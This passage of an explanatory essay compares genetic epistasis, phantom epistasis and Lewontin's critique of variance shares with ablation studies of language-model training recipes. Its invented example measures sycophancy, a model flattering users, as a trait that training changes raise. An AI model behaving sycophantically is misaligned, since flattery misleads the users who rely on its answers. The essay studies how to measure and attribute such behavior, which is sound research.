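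One more run, with all five changes and none of the minor ones, would help distinguish these explanations. If the behavior rises by 15 points, the five changes reinforce one another. If it rises by 5, the rest of the increase depends on the minor changes, alone or in combination with the major ones. The developers could then test the minor changes as a group, as Yang and colleagues did with common variants, since each effect might be too small to detect by itself.

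### False epistasis

In 2014, Hemani and colleagues seemed to have found the interactions between genetic variants that other geneticists were looking for. They studied the activity of 7,339 human genes and reported 30 pairs of interacting variants, which affected 19 of the genes. The interactions replicated in two other datasets. *Phantom epistasis through the lens of genealogies* (Ignatieva and Ferreira, 2025) describes what later happened to this result.

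Hemani and colleagues measured about 530,000 variants per person, a small part of the genome. Wood and colleagues repeated the analysis with whole-genome data. Once they accounted for the single variant most strongly associated with each gene's activity, none of the interactions remained significant. The pairs that seemed to interact were proxies for individual variants that the first study hadn't measured. Ignatieva and Ferreira list Hemani and colleagues' 2014 paper as retracted and note that the same group later reproduced such false interactions in simulations.

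This error is called phantom epistasis. It is the reverse of phantom heritability, because an additive effect looks like an interaction. In the simplest case, an unmeasured variant raises a trait by itself, and the people who have it are exactly those who have both of two measured variants. The trait is then higher only in people with both measured variants, which looks like synergy even though neither measured variant affects the trait.

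Genetic variants don't have to be perfectly correlated to produce a false interaction. In *Imperfect Linkage Disequilibrium Generates Phantom Epistasis (& Perils of Big Data)*, de los Campos, Sorensen and Toro (2019) showed that one can appear between two measured variants when they are correlated with each other and with an unmeasured third variant, but don't fully predict it. They used real UK Biobank genotypes to simulate a trait with purely additive effects. The test for interactions should have had a false positive rate of 5%, but the rate was as high as 28%.

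False positive rates were highest in the largest samples, of 250,000 people. The correlations between the variants are real, so more data makes their effect easier to detect. Replication gives little protection because the same variants are often correlated in the second dataset too. When the two measured variants were on different chromosomes, the false positive rate returned to about 5%.

Ignatieva and Ferreira trace these correlations to ancestry. People tend to inherit neighboring stretches of DNA together. If everyone with both measured variants inherited that part of the genome from one ancestor, a mutation in that ancestor could be present in exactly those people. Their software searches reconstructed family trees of DNA for groups that could share such a mutation, so it can flag a suspicious interaction even if nobody has measured the variant responsible.

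Developers have a simpler protection, which follows from a result in de los Campos and colleagues' paper. Let x₁ and x₂ record two interventions and z an unmeasured cause with an additive effect, all measured as differences from their averages. If x₂ is independent of x₁ and z together, then

average of z x₁ x₂ = (average of z x₁) × (average of x₂) = 0,

and z can't create a false interaction between x₁ and x₂. Randomly assigning just one of the two interventions is therefore enough, provided there are enough runs to average out chance correlations. Randomization doesn't help if the combination itself changes something else, such as the number of training steps. That requires matched training.

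Comparisons of existing models don't have this protection. For example, if developers who train on both code and synthetic mathematics problems also tend to filter their web text more carefully, and nobody records the filtering, its benefit can look like a synergy between code and mathematics. Hamidieh and colleagues' estimates from 52 open models have this weakness. Aliasing in a fractional factorial design can cause the same error if nobody records one of the interventions.

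### Shares depend on the population

The geneticist Richard Lewontin argued in *The Analysis of Variance and the Analysis of Causes* (1974) that even a correct division of variance applies only to the population in which researchers measured it. If two people build a wall by laying bricks, we can count the bricks each one laid, but if one mixes the mortar and the other lays the bricks, it makes no sense to ask how much of the wall each one built. Where causes interact like this, an analysis of variance describes how much the trait varies with each cause, given how common the different genes and environments are, but not what would happen if those genes or environments changed.

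In the invented sycophancy example, the thumbs reward adds 2 points without the memory change and 17 with it. Suppose half of a large group of models have the thumbs reward, independently of whether they have the memory change.

| Models with the memory change | Variance due to thumbs reward | Variance due to memory change | Variance due to interaction |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 17% | 55% | 28% |
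| 50% | 35% | 43% | 22% |
| 90% | 80% | 13% | 7% |

The thumbs reward has the same effects in every row, but its share of the variance rises from 17% to 80% as the memory change becomes more common. If every model had the thumbs reward, its share would be zero. In a survey of today's chatbots, supervised fine-tuning could explain almost none of the differences between them, simply because nearly all have had it.

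Intervening on a factor can also have a large effect even when that factor explains little of the variance. Zuk and colleagues give the example of HMG-CoA reductase, an enzyme that helps the body make cholesterol. Variants of its gene explain a tiny part of the differences in people's cholesterol levels, yet drugs that target the enzyme lower cholesterol a great deal. A developer who wants to change a behavior should likewise look at simple effects rather than shares of variance.

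Lewontin's alternative was to find out how each genotype develops in each environment. For training, this means measuring v(S) for every relevant combination S of interventions. Developers can sometimes do this, although human geneticists could never do the equivalent.

### How far the comparison goes

The most important difference between training and human genetics is that developers can run experiments. They can assign interventions at random, repeat a run with a new seed, and train the combination they want to know about. They can also measure the total effect directly, as v(all) − v(none), instead of inferring it from how similar related models are. So phantom heritability shouldn't arise in a well-designed ablation.

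Yeast experiments are a closer match, because researchers can cross strains and grow the offspring under controlled conditions. *Genetic interactions contribute less than additive effects to quantitative trait variation in yeast* (2015) found that additive effects explained 43% of the variation on average and two-way interactions 9%. Another 10% was repeatable but explained by neither. *Pervasive context-dependent effects in the genetic architecture of complex and quantitative traits* (2026) found a larger gap between total and additive genetic effects in a more recent cross. Genetic differences explained at least 95% of the variation in each of ten growth conditions, but additive effects explained only 38% to 76%. So non-additive effects can be large even when additive effects also explain a lot.

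Training interventions are also fewer and larger than gene variants. A set of 530,000 variants has about 140 billion pairs, which is one reason searches for epistasis have so little power. *Evaluation of epistasis detection methods for quantitative phenotypes* (Listopad, Renjith and Peng, 2026) tested several programs on simulated data, and the one with the highest overall detection rate found 55% of the interactions. Almost all the programs also reported so many false interactions that their results would be of little use alone. Eight training interventions have only 28 pairs, so a developer can test each pair directly.

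Large units may also interact more. Zuk and colleagues describe experiments in mice and rats that replaced one whole chromosome at a time with the corresponding chromosome from another strain. Each experiment is an add-one-in ablation with about 20 interventions. For dozens of traits, the separate effects added up to more than the effect of replacing the whole genome, typically about eight times as much.

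The argument that most variance is additive gives developers little reassurance. It holds in human populations largely because most genetic variants have one rare version, so few people have any particular combination of rare versions. But a finished model usually combines nearly every intervention in its recipe.

Genetics also has no equivalent of training order. A person has all their inherited variants from conception, so the formulas for epistasis don't need a term for the order in which they arrived.

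Outside investigators are in much the same position as human geneticists. Investigators usually can't retrain a commercial model, so they compare released models that differ in many undocumented ways. Models from one developer also resemble each other for reasons other than the intervention under study, just as siblings share more than genes. If investigators find an interaction in such data, they should first look for an unrecorded difference that could explain it. They should then try to reproduce the interaction by training small open models with at least one of the interventions assigned at random.
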